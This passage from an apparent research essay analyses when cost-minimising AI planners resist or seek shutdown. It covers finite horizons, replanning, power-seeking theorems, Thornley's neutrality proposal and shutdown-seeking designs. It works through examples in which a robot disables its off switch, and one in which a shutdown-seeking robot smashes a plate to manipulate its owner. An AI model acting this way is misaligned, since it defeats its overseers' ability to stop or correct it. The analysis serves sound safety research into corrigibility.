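| The discount rate is high | Becomes a horizon long enough for two visits | Becomes a horizon long enough for two visits |
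| The agent cannot get back to any state from training | Not relevant, since the cost is known | Only in entirely new surroundings |

Thorstad rejects the assumption of random selection. In his example, you find an unattended albino snake and could walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to frighten children. If you were equally likely to have learned any values that fit your past behavior, your chance of walking away would be at most one half and would fall with each additional option. But a person who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes won't steal an albino snake either. Thorstad argues that leading AI systems also learn features, such as what theft is, that carry over to new cases, though imperfectly.

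CoinRun partly supports both sides. The agent learned a wrong goal that its training had not ruled out. But that goal, reaching the end of the level, was simple and easy for a person to describe, unlike the countless arbitrary reward functions that also fitted its behavior in training.

### Which costs are typical?

A hand-written cost function is very different from a typical member of its orbit. Suppose a state records only the number of cups on the table, from 0 to 6, and whether the robot is on, which makes 14 states. Suppose also that the cost is the number of cups. The orbit of this function contains 681,080,400 versions, and only 5,040 of them, or one in 135,135, treat on and off alike for every number of cups. In all the others, there is at least one number of cups for which switching the robot off would change the cost, even if every cup stayed where it was.

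This does not make the hand-written function safe. The robot can clear cups only while it is on, so the function gives it a reason to stay on, whereas many of the haphazard versions would favor shutdown. Nobody drew the cost of Russell's coffee robot at random either. We can find out what a planner with a cost like this will do by comparing the total costs of its possible plans.

Many cost functions are only partly hand-written. When a planner uses a neural network to measure the distance to a goal image, the designer knows the distance formula but not how the network will encode an unfamiliar scene. Even a cost that counts cups depends on a detector that might mistake a bowl for a cup.

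The counting argument is strongest when the planner uses learned costs in unfamiliar states. Suppose the cost network's errors there are much larger than the real differences in cost between states. Off is one state with one error, but a planner that stays on can choose among n unfamiliar states and head for the one with the lowest predicted cost. If the errors are independent and come from the same distribution, that state has a lower predicted cost than Off with probability n/(n + 1).

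But networks usually make similar errors in similar states. If the 41 squares on the unfamiliar floor are carpet, tile or wood, and the network makes one error for each material, there are only three independent chances to beat Off, and the probability falls from 98% to 75%. The probability depends on how many kinds of states the network treats differently, which may be far smaller than the number of states.

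Designers can also make shutdown familiar. Thorstad is open to a proposal to give agents ample experience of shutdown requests during training. Each swap in Krakovna and Kramar's proof exchanges the rewards of the shutdown state and another unfamiliar state. If the agent has already seen shutdown in training, swapping the shutdown state's reward may produce a goal that no longer fits the agent's past behavior. For a planner with a learned cost, the designer would need to include examples of the switched-off robot in the cost network's training data and decide what cost to give them.

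## Whether a finite horizon removes the tendency

Turner and colleagues' result about shutdown concerns an agent that optimizes only for the long run. A planner that adds up costs over 25 steps has no reason to stay on for benefits that come after the 25th, but its short horizon doesn't remove reasons to stay on that bring benefits sooner.

### The symmetry argument over H steps

Turner and colleagues described each option by its discounted visits to every state, over an infinite future. Their proof needs only a small change to cover a planner that looks H steps ahead. In the adapted version, n(s) is the number of those H steps that a plan spends in state s, or the expected number if outcomes are random. The total cost of the plan is then

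$$\sum_s n(s)\,c(s)$$

For example, if a four-step plan takes a robot through a doorway and leaves it in the kitchen, the doorway has a count of 1 and the kitchen has a count of 3.

Now compare two possible first actions, a and b. Suppose we can relabel the states by exchanging some of them in pairs, so that every list of counts available after b becomes a list available after a. Let $C_a(c)$ be the lowest total cost available after a under the cost function c, and let c′ be the cost function we get by exchanging the costs of the same pairs of states. If b is strictly cheaper than a under c, then

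$$C_a(c')\;\le\; C_b(c)\;<\;C_a(c)\;\le\; C_b(c')$$

The first inequality holds because b's best plan under c has a copy that starts with a, and the copy's cost under c′ equals the original's cost under c. We assumed the second. The third holds because the cost under c′ of any plan that starts with b equals the cost of its copy under c, which is at least $C_a(c)$. So a has a strictly lower cost than b under c′.

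As in the original proof, this pairing means that at least as many versions in every orbit favor a as favor b, whatever the horizon. If the planner has other actions, the exchange must leave their costs unchanged to ensure that a is the best action overall at least as often as b.

The proof allows steps to have different weights. Shrinking the weights by a factor of γ at each step gives discounting. If all the weight is on step H, the proof covers a planner that scores only its final state. A separate terminal cost would have to be exchanged too.

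### What the proof needs for shutdown

If a robot switches itself off in the first step, it spends all H steps in the shutdown state, Off. A copy of this plan must spend all H steps in some other single state, so the proof applies to shutdown only if the robot can enter such a state in the first step and stay there until the last.

Many robots have such a state, because they can wait where they are. If a robot has m such states, we can swap Off with each one, and the versions that favor staying on outnumber those that favor shutdown by at least m to 1. The robot on the unfamiliar floor had five such states.

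The entry states make the condition fail in the eight-state example when H is 2 or more. The proof then gives no guarantee in either direction, so we have to work out how often staying on has the lower cost.

### One step on the way

Suppose that if the robot stays on, it spends one step in a *transit state* and then chooses among k states where it can remain. If it switches off, it stays in Off permanently. Each state's cost is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

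Let T be the cost of the transit state, M the lowest of the k costs, and O the cost of Off. Staying on has an average cost of (T + (H − 1)M)/H per step, compared with O for shutting down. Since O is uniform, the chance that it exceeds any given number x between 0 and 1 is 1 − x. The chance that staying on is cheaper is therefore 1 minus its expected average cost. T averages 1/2 and M averages 1/(k + 1), so the chance is

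$$1-\frac1H\left(\frac12+\frac{H-1}{k+1}\right)=\frac{k}{k+1}-\frac{k-1}{2(k+1)H}$$

With k = 2, this is 1/2 at H = 1 and 7/12 at H = 2, and it approaches 2/3 as H grows.

An agent that discounts an infinite future gives the transit state a share of 1 − γ of the total weight and everything afterward a share of γ. The planner gives them shares of 1/H and 1 − 1/H. So the two have exactly the same chance of staying on when γ = 1 − 1/H:

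| Horizon H | Matching γ | Chance of staying on, k = 2 | Chance of staying on, k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| 25 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

When the useful choices are one step away, most of the tendency is present with a horizon of ten steps. If they are immediately available, with no transit state, the chance is k/(k + 1) at every horizon, including H = 1.

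The same conversion is common in research on planning. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) note in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that planners searching a tree of possible actions usually turn the discount factor γ into a horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps.

### Twenty steps on the way

Suppose instead that the robot must pass through d transit states, each with its own random cost. While H is no greater than d, none of its plans reach the point where it has a choice. The chance that staying on is cheaper is then exactly 1/2. For longer horizons, it is

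$$1-\frac1H\left(\frac d2+\frac{H-d}{k+1}\right)$$

With d = 20 and k = 9, this gives 0.50 at H = 20, 0.70 at H = 40 and 0.86 at H = 200.

Discounting works differently here, because it never ignores the future completely. Turner proved a formula for the POWER of a state followed by a forced delay, when rewards are independent and have the same distribution. It mixes the average reward, with weight 1 − γᵈ, and the POWER available at the end of the delay, with weight γᵈ. In this example, the chance of staying on follows the same formula:

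$$(1-\gamma^{d})\cdot\frac12+\gamma^{d}\cdot\frac{k}{k+1}$$

A planner that scores only its final state differs from both. With a horizon of up to 20 steps, it compares one transit state with Off. With a horizon of 21 steps, it can end in any of nine other states, and the costs of the transit states don't matter.

| Horizon H | Adds up H steps | Discounts with γ = 1 − 1/H | Scores only step H |
|---|---|---|---|
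| 10 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 21 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| 40 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| 200 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The conversion γ = 1 − 1/H is exact for a delay of one step but not for longer ones. The planner gives choices that come after a delay of d steps a weight of 1 − d/H, or zero if they fall beyond its horizon, while the discounting agent gives them (1 − 1/H)ᵈ, which is never smaller. With H = 10, for example, the discounting agent still gives some weight to what happens after step 20, which the planner ignores.

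The difference is large for Russell's coffee robot, which disables its off switch first only if H is at least 7. If the same robot instead discounts an infinite future, disabling the switch raises its chance of success from 0.59 to 0.9 but delays the coffee by a step. Disabling the switch is then better when 0.9γ exceeds 0.59, so a γ of 0.66 is enough. The conversion gives a horizon of less than three steps for that γ, even though the coffee takes five to deliver.

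A designer who wants a planner to ignore slow routes should limit its plans to a fixed number of steps, because heavy discounting makes those routes less attractive but doesn't rule them out.

### Fast routes and slow routes

For a fixed number of options at the end, a short horizon excludes routes to power that take longer than the horizon, but not faster ones. The household robot's 20-step plans cover ten seconds, which is long enough to lock the kitchen door or move out of the owner's reach, but not to build a second power supply or talk the owner into leaving the robot on overnight.

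A finite horizon limits the number of steps in a plan, but each step can take a long time. In LeCun's hierarchical design, the top level plans in steps as large as getting to the airport, so a ten-step plan at that level might cover a day or more. A route that is too slow to fit within the horizon at a lower level may therefore fit at a higher one.

A short horizon also affects which kinds of power are useful. Turner proved that when γ is 0, each action has a certain outcome, and rewards are drawn independently from one distribution, the actions that lead to the most POWER are those that lead to the state with the most immediate successors, regardless of what happens after those successors.

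Suppose one hallway opens immediately onto nine spots, all leading to the same closet, where the robot gets stuck. A second hallway takes 20 steps and ends in nine rooms where the robot can stay. With independent uniform costs, the best plan through the first hallway has an expected average cost of 0.30 over two steps, compared with 0.50 through the second. Over 40 steps, the expected average is 0.49 through the first and 0.30 through the second. A planner with a short horizon usually does better with the first hallway, even though the robot gets stuck there.

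### Half of all cost functions is still many

A planner stays on if its cost function gives the first few transit states a lower average cost than Off. Half of the random cost functions do this, so a chance of 1/2 doesn't mean that the planner is indifferent.

If we know the cost function, we can calculate the horizon at which the planner's choice changes. Suppose Off costs 0.5 per step, each of the 20 transit states costs 0.6, and the best state at the end costs 0.1 per step. Over a horizon of H ≥ 20 steps, staying on costs 12 + 0.1(H − 20) and shutting down costs 0.5H. The planner shuts down for horizons of up to 24 steps, is indifferent at 25, and stays on at 26 or more. If each transit state costs 0.4 instead, it stays on at every horizon.

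The first of these planners would pass every shutdown test at H = 20 and fail at H = 30, even with the same cost function and world model. A designer who lengthens the horizon to improve performance would have to repeat the tests.

The figure of 1/2 also depends on the symmetry of the uniform distribution. Suppose instead that each state independently has a 10% chance of costing 1 and otherwise costs nothing, as might happen if the only costs are penalties in a few places. Off then probably costs nothing, while a walk through 20 transit states probably includes at least one penalty. At every horizon of 20 steps or more, shutting down costs strictly less than staying on in 79% of cases, and staying on costs strictly less in only 10%.

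An agent that maximizes average reward would ignore the penalties incurred before it reaches its long-run behavior. For that agent, the two options tie about 90% of the time, staying on is better about 10% of the time, and shutting down is almost never strictly better. The planner breaks most of those ties in favor of shutdown, however long its finite horizon is. This is consistent with Turner's result that a strict preference in the patient limit also holds just below that limit, because that result requires a continuous distribution of rewards and the costs here are always 0 or 1.

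The opposite can also happen. If 90% of states cost 1 and the rest are free, the walk will probably include at least one free state, and a 20-step planner stays on in 79% of cases.

### Planners that score only the last state

Counting is simplest when only the state at step H has a cost. Suppose the robot can be in Off or in any of n other states at that step, and all their costs are different. Across all permutations of these costs, each of the n + 1 states has the lowest cost equally often, so shutdown is best for 1 in n + 1 permutations. Turner and Tadepalli's Pac-Man example, with one fatal outcome and two others, is the case n = 2.

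In this setting, the horizon matters only through n, the number of states within reach. On the unfamiliar floor, the robot can be in any of 2H² + 2H + 1 squares at step H:

| Horizon H | Squares within reach | Share of permutations where shutdown is best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 in 6 |
| 5 | 61 | 1 in 62 |
| 10 | 221 | 1 in 222 |
| 25 | 1,301 | 1 in 1,302 |

The last row has the same horizon as *Causal-JEPA*'s planner, but it would be a poor estimate of how often such a planner accepts shutdown. The planner's cost is a distance to a goal, which is very different from an arbitrary assignment of costs to squares.

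### How behavior changes with the horizon

These examples all compare random cost functions in one environment. Jiang and colleagues instead fixed one reward function and varied the environment's transitions. Their setup is closer to the situation of a designer who has already chosen a cost.

They counted the policies that could be optimal in at least one such environment. At γ = 0, there is only one if no rewards tie. As γ rises, the set gains policies and never loses any. With 10 states and 2 actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies can be optimal when γ is close enough to 1, unless the highest reward is available in every state.

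Their proof that no policy leaves the set uses a slowed version of the world, in which each action has some probability of leaving the state unchanged. With the right probability, a more patient agent in the slowed world ranks all policies exactly as a less patient agent does in the original world. For example, if actions have no effect about 91% of the time, an agent with γ = 0.99 ranks policies as an agent with γ = 0.9 does in the original world. A route to power that takes 11 times as long on average is as attractive to the first agent as the original route is to the second.

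The count depends on keeping the reward function fixed. Turner and colleagues proved that we can make the policies that are optimal at one discount rate optimal at any other rate between 0 and 1 by changing the reward function. An impatient agent can therefore behave like a patient one if its rewards already include the value of what comes later. Similarly, a short horizon doesn't rule out long-term behavior if the cost function accounts for later outcomes.

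Turner proved that the same policies are optimal at every discount factor γ strictly between 0 and 1 if outcomes are certain and a single state has a reward of 1 while all others have 0. The agent takes the shortest path to the rewarded state. A planner with a fixed horizon of H steps also takes that path if the goal is within H steps, but if the goal is farther away, all its plans score the same. The coffee robot also has a single goal, but its best plan depends on γ because someone might switch it off on the way.

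In most environments, the optimal action can change with γ for some reward function. Turner showed that in deterministic environments this happens exactly when some reward function can make the agent choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. For a given reward function, the ranking of two policies can reverse at most 2|S| − 1 times as γ goes from 0 to 1, where |S| is the number of states.

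*On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2024) uses the term *Blackwell discount factor* for a value of γ above which the optimal policy's value no longer depends on planning any further ahead. One exists for every reward function in a finite environment, so the optimal choice eventually stops changing as γ rises. In the earlier choice between a nearby state worth 0.995 per step and a farther one worth 1, this threshold is 0.995 if the step on the way gives no reward. For a planner that adds up rewards over H steps, the choice switches at H = 200. If the cost function is known, a designer can calculate such a threshold in a small model.

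Without discounting, a planner's best option may keep changing as the horizon gets longer. *Optimising for the long game* (2025), a study of models used to plan energy systems, gives an example based on work by Bean and Smith in 1984. One option has a cost that rises steadily, and the other has a cost that alternates above and below the first. With no discounting, the cheaper option keeps switching however long the horizon is. With a discount of 3% a year, it stops switching after about 17 years. If a planner that doesn't discount accepted shutdown at H = 20 and H = 40, that wouldn't guarantee it would accept shutdown at H = 30.

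### Evidence from information gathering

*Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) found a similar difference between fast and slow payoffs in an experiment on another instrumental subgoal, gathering information. It compared an agent that assigns value to information with one that plans only for reward. In the Tiger problem, which has a single observation action, both agents succeeded at least 99% of the time at every discount rate.

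Two other problems, Diagnosis and Bandit, required more observations. Valuing information gave no advantage at γ = 0.9 or 0.95. At γ = 0.99, the agent that valued information had a success rate 7 percentage points higher on Diagnosis and 22 points higher on Bandit. The paper attributes the change to a horizon long enough for the agent to benefit from a series of observations. These agents were not seeking power, but the result suggests that a modest increase in γ can change behavior abruptly when a subgoal takes several steps to become useful.

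### Why horizons may get longer

Designers have reasons unrelated to safety to keep horizons short, such as limiting the amount of search. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) defines an environment's *effective planning window*, W, as the smallest number of steps a planner must look ahead for its choices to be optimal over the whole task. With A possible actions, the paper's bound on the experience needed to learn the task grows in proportion to Aᵂ, so with five actions, each additional step multiplies the bound by five.

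Long plans also magnify the errors of a learned world model. Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random environments with 10 states and 2 actions, judging performance at γ = 0.99. When the agent learned its model from only a few short runs, it did better by planning with a lower γ. With more data, the best γ rose. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that the set of policies that can be optimal seems to grow gradually with γ, which makes γ a useful setting for designers to adjust.

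Lefebvre and Durand found that a short horizon can also help when the agent can't observe the whole state. They built on *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, in which Jiang, Singh and Tewari studied planners with accurate models. Under the resulting bound, planning over too short a horizon loses little value if actions barely affect what happens next, or if all states are about equally good. Permanent shutdown can badly violate the second condition, because an agent that enters a bad state can't leave it.

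When world models are poor, designers have a practical reason to use short horizons, which also keep the planner from considering slow routes to power. As the models improve, the best-performing horizon gets longer, and the planner can consider more of those routes.

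## How the cost function treats being switched off

For a planner with one known cost function, the question of shutdown comes down to comparing two numbers. Let $C_{\text{prevent}}(H)$ be the lowest predicted total cost of any H-step plan that prevents shutdown, and $C_{\text{allow}}(H)$ the lowest of any plan that allows it. The planner resists shutdown only if

$$C_{\text{prevent}}(H) < C_{\text{allow}}(H)$$

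This comparison needs no distribution over goals. The two totals depend on the horizon, the world model, and a cost of being off that the designer may never have thought about.

### A robot ten steps from its goal

Suppose a robot is ten steps from its goal, and the cost of each state is the remaining distance. Its owner will switch it off after step 4. The robot can prevent this by using one of its first four steps to disable the switch, but it doesn't move during that step.

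Suppose first that the cost keeps accruing after shutdown. If the robot leaves the switch alone, it stops six steps from the goal and incurs a cost of 6 on every remaining step. With H = 5, its total is 9 + 8 + 7 + 6 + 6 = 36. The lowest-cost way to prevent shutdown is to disable the switch at step 4, because disabling it earlier would raise the cost of more steps. That plan's total is 9 + 8 + 7 + 7 + 6 = 37, so the robot leaves the switch alone.

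| Horizon H | Disables the switch | Allows shutdown, cost keeps accruing | Allows shutdown, cost stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37 | 36 | 30 |
| 6 | 42 | 42 | 30 |
| 7 | 46 | 48 | 30 |
| 8 | 49 | 54 | 30 |
| 10 | 52 | 66 | 30 |

At H = 6 the two plans tie, and from H = 7 the robot disables the switch. (These are single plans. A robot that replans can behave differently.)

At H = 7, disabling the switch lowers the total cost by only 2, so a one-time penalty above 2 for touching the switch is enough to stop the robot from disabling it. The penalty must exceed 5 at H = 8 and 14 at H = 10. Beyond H = 11, each extra step raises the required penalty by 6, because a working robot would already be at its goal, while a switched-off one would still add cost for its distance from the goal. This fits the theorem about patient agents in Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024).

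When shutdown is uncertain, the planner compares expected total costs. At H = 7, a plan that leaves the switch alone has a total cost of 48 with shutdown and 42 without it, so disabling the switch lowers the expected total only if the probability of shutdown is above two thirds. At H = 10, the probability only has to be above one third.

Now suppose the cost stops accumulating at shutdown. Leaving the switch alone gives a total cost of 30 at every horizon in the table, and disabling it always gives a higher total, so this robot never disables the switch. But if it could switch itself off in the first step, it would, for a total cost of zero.

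The result is similar if the cost function counts the robot's frozen distance only once, as in Krakovna and Kramar's model of shutdown. Leaving the switch alone then has a total cost of 36 at any horizon of five or more, and the robot never disables the switch. If it could switch itself off, it would still do so immediately, for a total cost of 10.

Planners and reinforcement learning systems tend to treat shutdown differently by default. A planner that always predicts H states also adds up H costs. If its model correctly predicts that a switched-off robot stays where it is, the robot's distance from the goal keeps adding to the total. In reinforcement learning, shutdown often ends the episode, and nothing after that affects the total.

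### Why a cost of zero isn't neutral

Adding the same constant to every reward normally doesn't affect an agent's choices, because it changes the total of every plan by the same amount. This is no longer true if rewards stop being counted at shutdown.

For example, a designer might reward the robot for progress with 10 minus the remaining distance at each step, and nothing after shutdown. With H = 5, leaving the switch alone earns 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, and disabling it at step 4 earns 1 + 2 + 3 + 3 + 4 = 13. The robot now disables the switch, although this reward ranks all plans without a shutdown exactly as the old cost did.

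In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved a similar result for AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, and its variants. The probabilities these agents assign to their next observation can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpreted the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies and observes nothing more. They proved that, for an agent maximizing expected reward, death in this sense is equivalent to entering a permanent state with a reward of 0.

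They then considered a variant that knows its true environment. If all rewards are zero or positive and some available action has positive value, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Moving the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] therefore turns death from the worst outcome into the best.

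A planner has an incentive to seek shutdown if its cost, such as a distance or an error, stops accumulating when it is switched off. If the designer rewrites the same task to award points for progress, the planner has an incentive to avoid shutdown instead.

AIXI itself has to learn about its environment, and Martin and colleagues found that this distorts its estimate of the risk of death. Each time it survives a risk, it becomes more confident that there was none, and it can never observe its own death, which would correct the mistake. Its estimate of the probability of death from the actions it takes eventually goes to zero, even if the real risk remains. It may still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

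If a planner's world model learns only from recordings made while the robot was on, it may never predict shutdown. Disabling the switch would then take a step without reducing the predicted cost, so the planner would have no reason to do it. That could change if someone later improves the model so that it predicts shutdown.

### Evidence from imitation learning

The effect also appears in ordinary machine learning. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues studied systems that learn a task by imitating an expert. A network called the discriminator learns to tell the expert's behavior from the learner's, and the learner gets a reward when the discriminator mistakes its behavior for the expert's. Many of these methods implicitly assign a reward of zero to everything after an episode ends.

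One common reward formula is never negative, so the learner earns more by keeping the episode going. Kostrikov and colleagues illustrated this with an expert that moves from a first state to a second and then to a goal, where the episode ends. A learner that returns to the first state once before finishing collects an extra reward. With their example values and γ = 0.99, the expert's path earns about 0.77 and the looping path about 1.06.

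They then replaced the learned reward with a constant positive one by fixing the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every action. They used it to train a simulated robot called Hopper, whose task includes a bonus for surviving. Without any expert demonstrations, Hopper reached about a third of the expert's score.

Negative rewards have the opposite effect. Early in training, the discriminator can easily recognize an unskilled learner, and under some reward formulas this makes most rewards negative. Kostrikov and colleagues report that learners then commonly end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

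They fixed this by explicitly marking the state after an episode ends and learning a reward for it from the expert's behavior. On tasks with a simulated robot arm, a learner with the always-positive reward and no such marking failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations, while the corrected method quickly learned to imitate people. These systems learned policies by trial and error instead of planning, and the end of an episode is not the same as being switched off. But learners and planners both choose by total score, so what the score includes after the end can affect both.

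### Why one number is hard to choose

A designer could likewise give the shutdown state an explicit cost. Suppose the robot pays a fixed cost on every step it is off, and that it can also switch itself off in the first step. With H = 7, the totals are:

| Cost per step of being off | Switches itself off at once | Leaves the switch alone | Disables the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 46 |
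| 5 | 35 | 45 | 46 |
| 6 | 42 | 48 | 46 |
| 7 | 49 | 51 | 46 |
| 10 | 70 | 60 | 46 |

The robot switches itself off below about 6.6 and disables the switch above that. Leaving the switch alone is never the lowest-cost plan, and the same is true for this robot at every horizon of five or more.

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) describes the general difficulty as a "knife edge". Under some innocuous-seeming conditions, an agent is sure to neither seek nor resist shutdown only if it values a shorter life and a longer one exactly equally, and even a slight improvement to either one makes their values unequal.

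One response is to vary the cost of being off so that it always matches the cost of staying on. After a shutdown at step 4, the robot could incur costs of 5, 4 and 3, the distances it would have had if it had kept going. Leaving the switch alone then costs 42 at H = 7, and disabling it still costs 46. Switching itself off at once also costs 42, so the robot gains nothing from it, and even a tiny cost for pressing the button makes it worse than leaving the switch alone.

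Stuart Armstrong and others have developed methods of this kind, usually called *indifference* methods. Thornley objects that Armstrong's agents behave as if certain that nobody will ever shut them down. They have no incentive to keep their off switch working, and they make long-term investments even if they will almost certainly be shut down before the investments pay off.

### Preferences only between lives of equal length

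Thornley proposes training agents that have preferences between lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths, where length is the number of steps before shutdown. Thornley defines preference by behavior, so an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

The argument also requires that an agent with no preference between several outcomes won't give up anything to make one of them more likely. In Thornley's example, someone who likes every flavor on an ice cream shop's prize wheel equally has no reason to bribe the seller to bias the wheel. An agent with no preference between long and short lives likewise won't give up anything to make a long life more likely, a property Thornley calls *Neutrality*.

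In Thornley's example, an agent that cares only about paperclips can allow shutdown or resist it. Resisting costs one paperclip now but raises the chance of surviving to make two more from 10% to 90%:

| Choice | Paperclips if shutdown comes early | Paperclips if it comes late | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

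An agent that maximizes the expected number of paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each length of life. It allows shutdown because doing so gives one more paperclip for either length.

The same reasoning applies to the robot ten steps from its goal if its cost keeps accruing after shutdown. At H = 7, leaving the switch alone costs 48 if shutdown comes after step 4 and 42 if it doesn't. Disabling the switch costs 52 if shutdown comes anyway and 46 if it doesn't. Leaving the switch alone costs less in both cases.

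If the robot's model predicts with certainty that disabling the switch will prevent shutdown, its two plans keep it running for different lengths of time, and it chooses between them at random. Thornley replies that a competent agent never treats any length as impossible, because no later evidence could then change that belief. But a planner with a deterministic model treats every length except the predicted one as impossible. Its designer could instead score every plan against the same list of possible shutdown times, with fixed weights. Thornley derives a similar rule, in which the agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how its choice affects the probability of each length.

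Neutrality prevents resistance to shutdown only when resisting would hinder the agent's goal. Thornley thinks it almost always would, since resisting takes time or energy that the agent could use to pursue that goal. An exception would be an agent that builds a factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of its only shutdown button. Thornley suggests providing several independent ways to shut the agent down.

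Neutral agents can also be reckless. In Thornley's example, an agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing. Stealing raises the chance of early shutdown from 1% to 99%, and an agent that avoids early shutdown earns another $100. Working has an expected value of $100 and stealing about $3, but a neutral agent steals because stealing earns $1 more whether or not the agent is shut down early. Thornley accepts this as a downside but points out that people can still shut the agent down and retrain it to care about not stealing.

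A more technical problem is that a neutral agent may commit in advance to resist shutdown only if it receives good news. Good news then becomes more common among the runs in which the agent stays on for a long time, which raises the average value of those runs. Thornley expects this to be rare in practice because committing in advance also uses resources.

### The price of neutrality

Thorstad mainly objects that neutrality makes agents less useful, because staying on longer is often the best way to do more good. He compares a neutral agent to someone who ignores that paying taxes makes jail less likely, and reasons that they will be better off not having paid whether or not they go to jail.

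Thornley considers a similar comparison and replies that the reasoning is a mistake only for someone who prefers the outcome that paying makes more likely. A neutral agent has no such preference between long and short lives. This reply defends the agent's consistency, but Thorstad objects to its performance, and the agent's owner may well care how long it keeps working.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested the proposal in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. They trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds, where pressing a button could make the game last longer. Their method lowered the reward for repeatedly choosing games of the same length, so the agents learned to vary the length at random. On new grids, these agents scored higher on Usefulness than ordinary agents trained with the same algorithm, by 11% for one algorithm and 18% for the other.

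This result doesn't answer Thorstad, because Usefulness measures the coins an agent collects as a share of the most it could have collected in a game of that length. In one of his examples, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button, and the agent has time to collect both coins only in the longer game. An agent that always presses the button and one that chooses the length at random can both have a perfect Usefulness score, although the first collects more coins. Adding coins that can be reached only in the longer game can make this difference arbitrarily large.

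Cullen and colleagues also trained two language models and tested them in a new setting where they could pay to influence when shutdown happened. Training lowered the average probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model.

Physical robots may lose less performance than it first appears. Thornley suggests defining shutdown as receiving a particular signal, so that a breakdown doesn't count. A neutral robot then still has a reason to wait for traffic to pass, because being hit by a car would make it less useful without changing when it receives the signal.

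### Making shutdown the goal

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose the opposite approach, an AI system whose only final goal is to be shut down. Its designers put up obstacles to shutdown and remove them when the system completes tasks for people. For example, they could lock the shutdown button in a safe and offer access in exchange for work. If the system learned to hack, it would break the safe's codes and switch itself off.

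The goal works as a tripwire for dangerous abilities. Martin and colleagues had suggested something similar using negative rewards, but warned that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk and would need a relatively safe way to destroy itself.

Goldstein and Robinson see another advantage in the goal of shutting down, because an agent that achieves it can't do anything further. An agent that wants at least a thousand paperclips, by contrast, can never be completely certain it has made them, so it may keep using resources to check or to make more.

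A planner could pursue the goal of being switched off with a cost of 1 for each step it is on and 0 for each step it is off. Suppose the owner promises to switch a household robot off as soon as it finishes a task that takes ten steps. If the horizon H is 5 steps, every honest plan has a cost of 5, so starting the task does not lower the cost. The planner needs a longer horizon or an additional cost that measures progress.

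The main objection, which Goldstein and Robinson attribute to Nate Soares and colleagues, is that such a system would manipulate people into shutting it down. The household robot might smash a plate on its second step so that its alarmed owner switches it off on the third. That plan costs 2, while finishing the task costs 10. A short horizon makes the problem worse, because at H = 5 the robot can reach shutdown within the horizon by smashing the plate but not by finishing the task.

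Goldstein and Robinson reply that this is a problem of designing the right obstacles, and that failures are relatively safe because they end in shutdown. They suggest shutting a misbehaving system down slowly, leaving it just too little computing power to cause further trouble, so that doing the task would be the quicker way to reach its goal. In the plate example, the owner would have to keep the robot almost off, but still incurring its cost of 1 per step, for more than eight steps.

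This works only if the designers anticipate how the system might misbehave and the punishment doesn't come too late. If a robot threatened someone with a knife, its owner might have no safe choice but to switch it off immediately. Goldstein and Robinson also concede that the system may resist attempts to change its goal.

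## Whether replanning and learned terminal costs restore a long horizon

A planner that ignores everything after step H may still behave, over many steps, like one with a much longer horizon. If it replans after every action, a hundred steps of behavior come from a hundred plans, and a learned terminal cost can add an estimate of the costs that come after each plan ends.

### Replanning next to an off switch

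Replanning can make a difference for the robot that starts ten steps from its goal and whose owner will switch it off after step 4. If its cost, the remaining distance, keeps accruing after shutdown, its first plan at H = 5 leaves the switch alone. But the robot replans after each step, and each new plan covers one more time step after the shutdown.

| Steps taken | Distance to the goal | Leave the switch alone | Disable it at the last moment | Next action |
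|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 36 | 37 | Move |
| 1 | 9 | 33 | 33 | Move |
| 2 | 8 | 31 | 29 | Move |
| 3 | 7 | 30 | 25 | Disable the switch |

After two steps, the best plan includes disabling the switch, but the robot moves first because that keeps the distance lower in the meantime. After three steps, it disables the switch. If it moved once more instead, it would stop at a distance of 6 and add 6 on each of the five steps, for a total of 30. Disabling the switch gives a total of 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 = 25. The robot's cost function, world model and horizon have not changed since the start.

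The same comparison works for other horizons, as long as the goal is out of reach within the plan. One step before shutdown, disabling the switch adds 1 to the cost of the first step, because the robot doesn't move. On the second step, the two plans have equal costs. After that, the working robot gets closer to the goal while the switched-off one stays put, so disabling saves 1 on the third step, 2 on the fourth and H − 2 on the last. The net saving is

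$$\bigl(1+2+\dots+(H-2)\bigr)-1=\frac{(H-1)(H-2)}{2}-1$$

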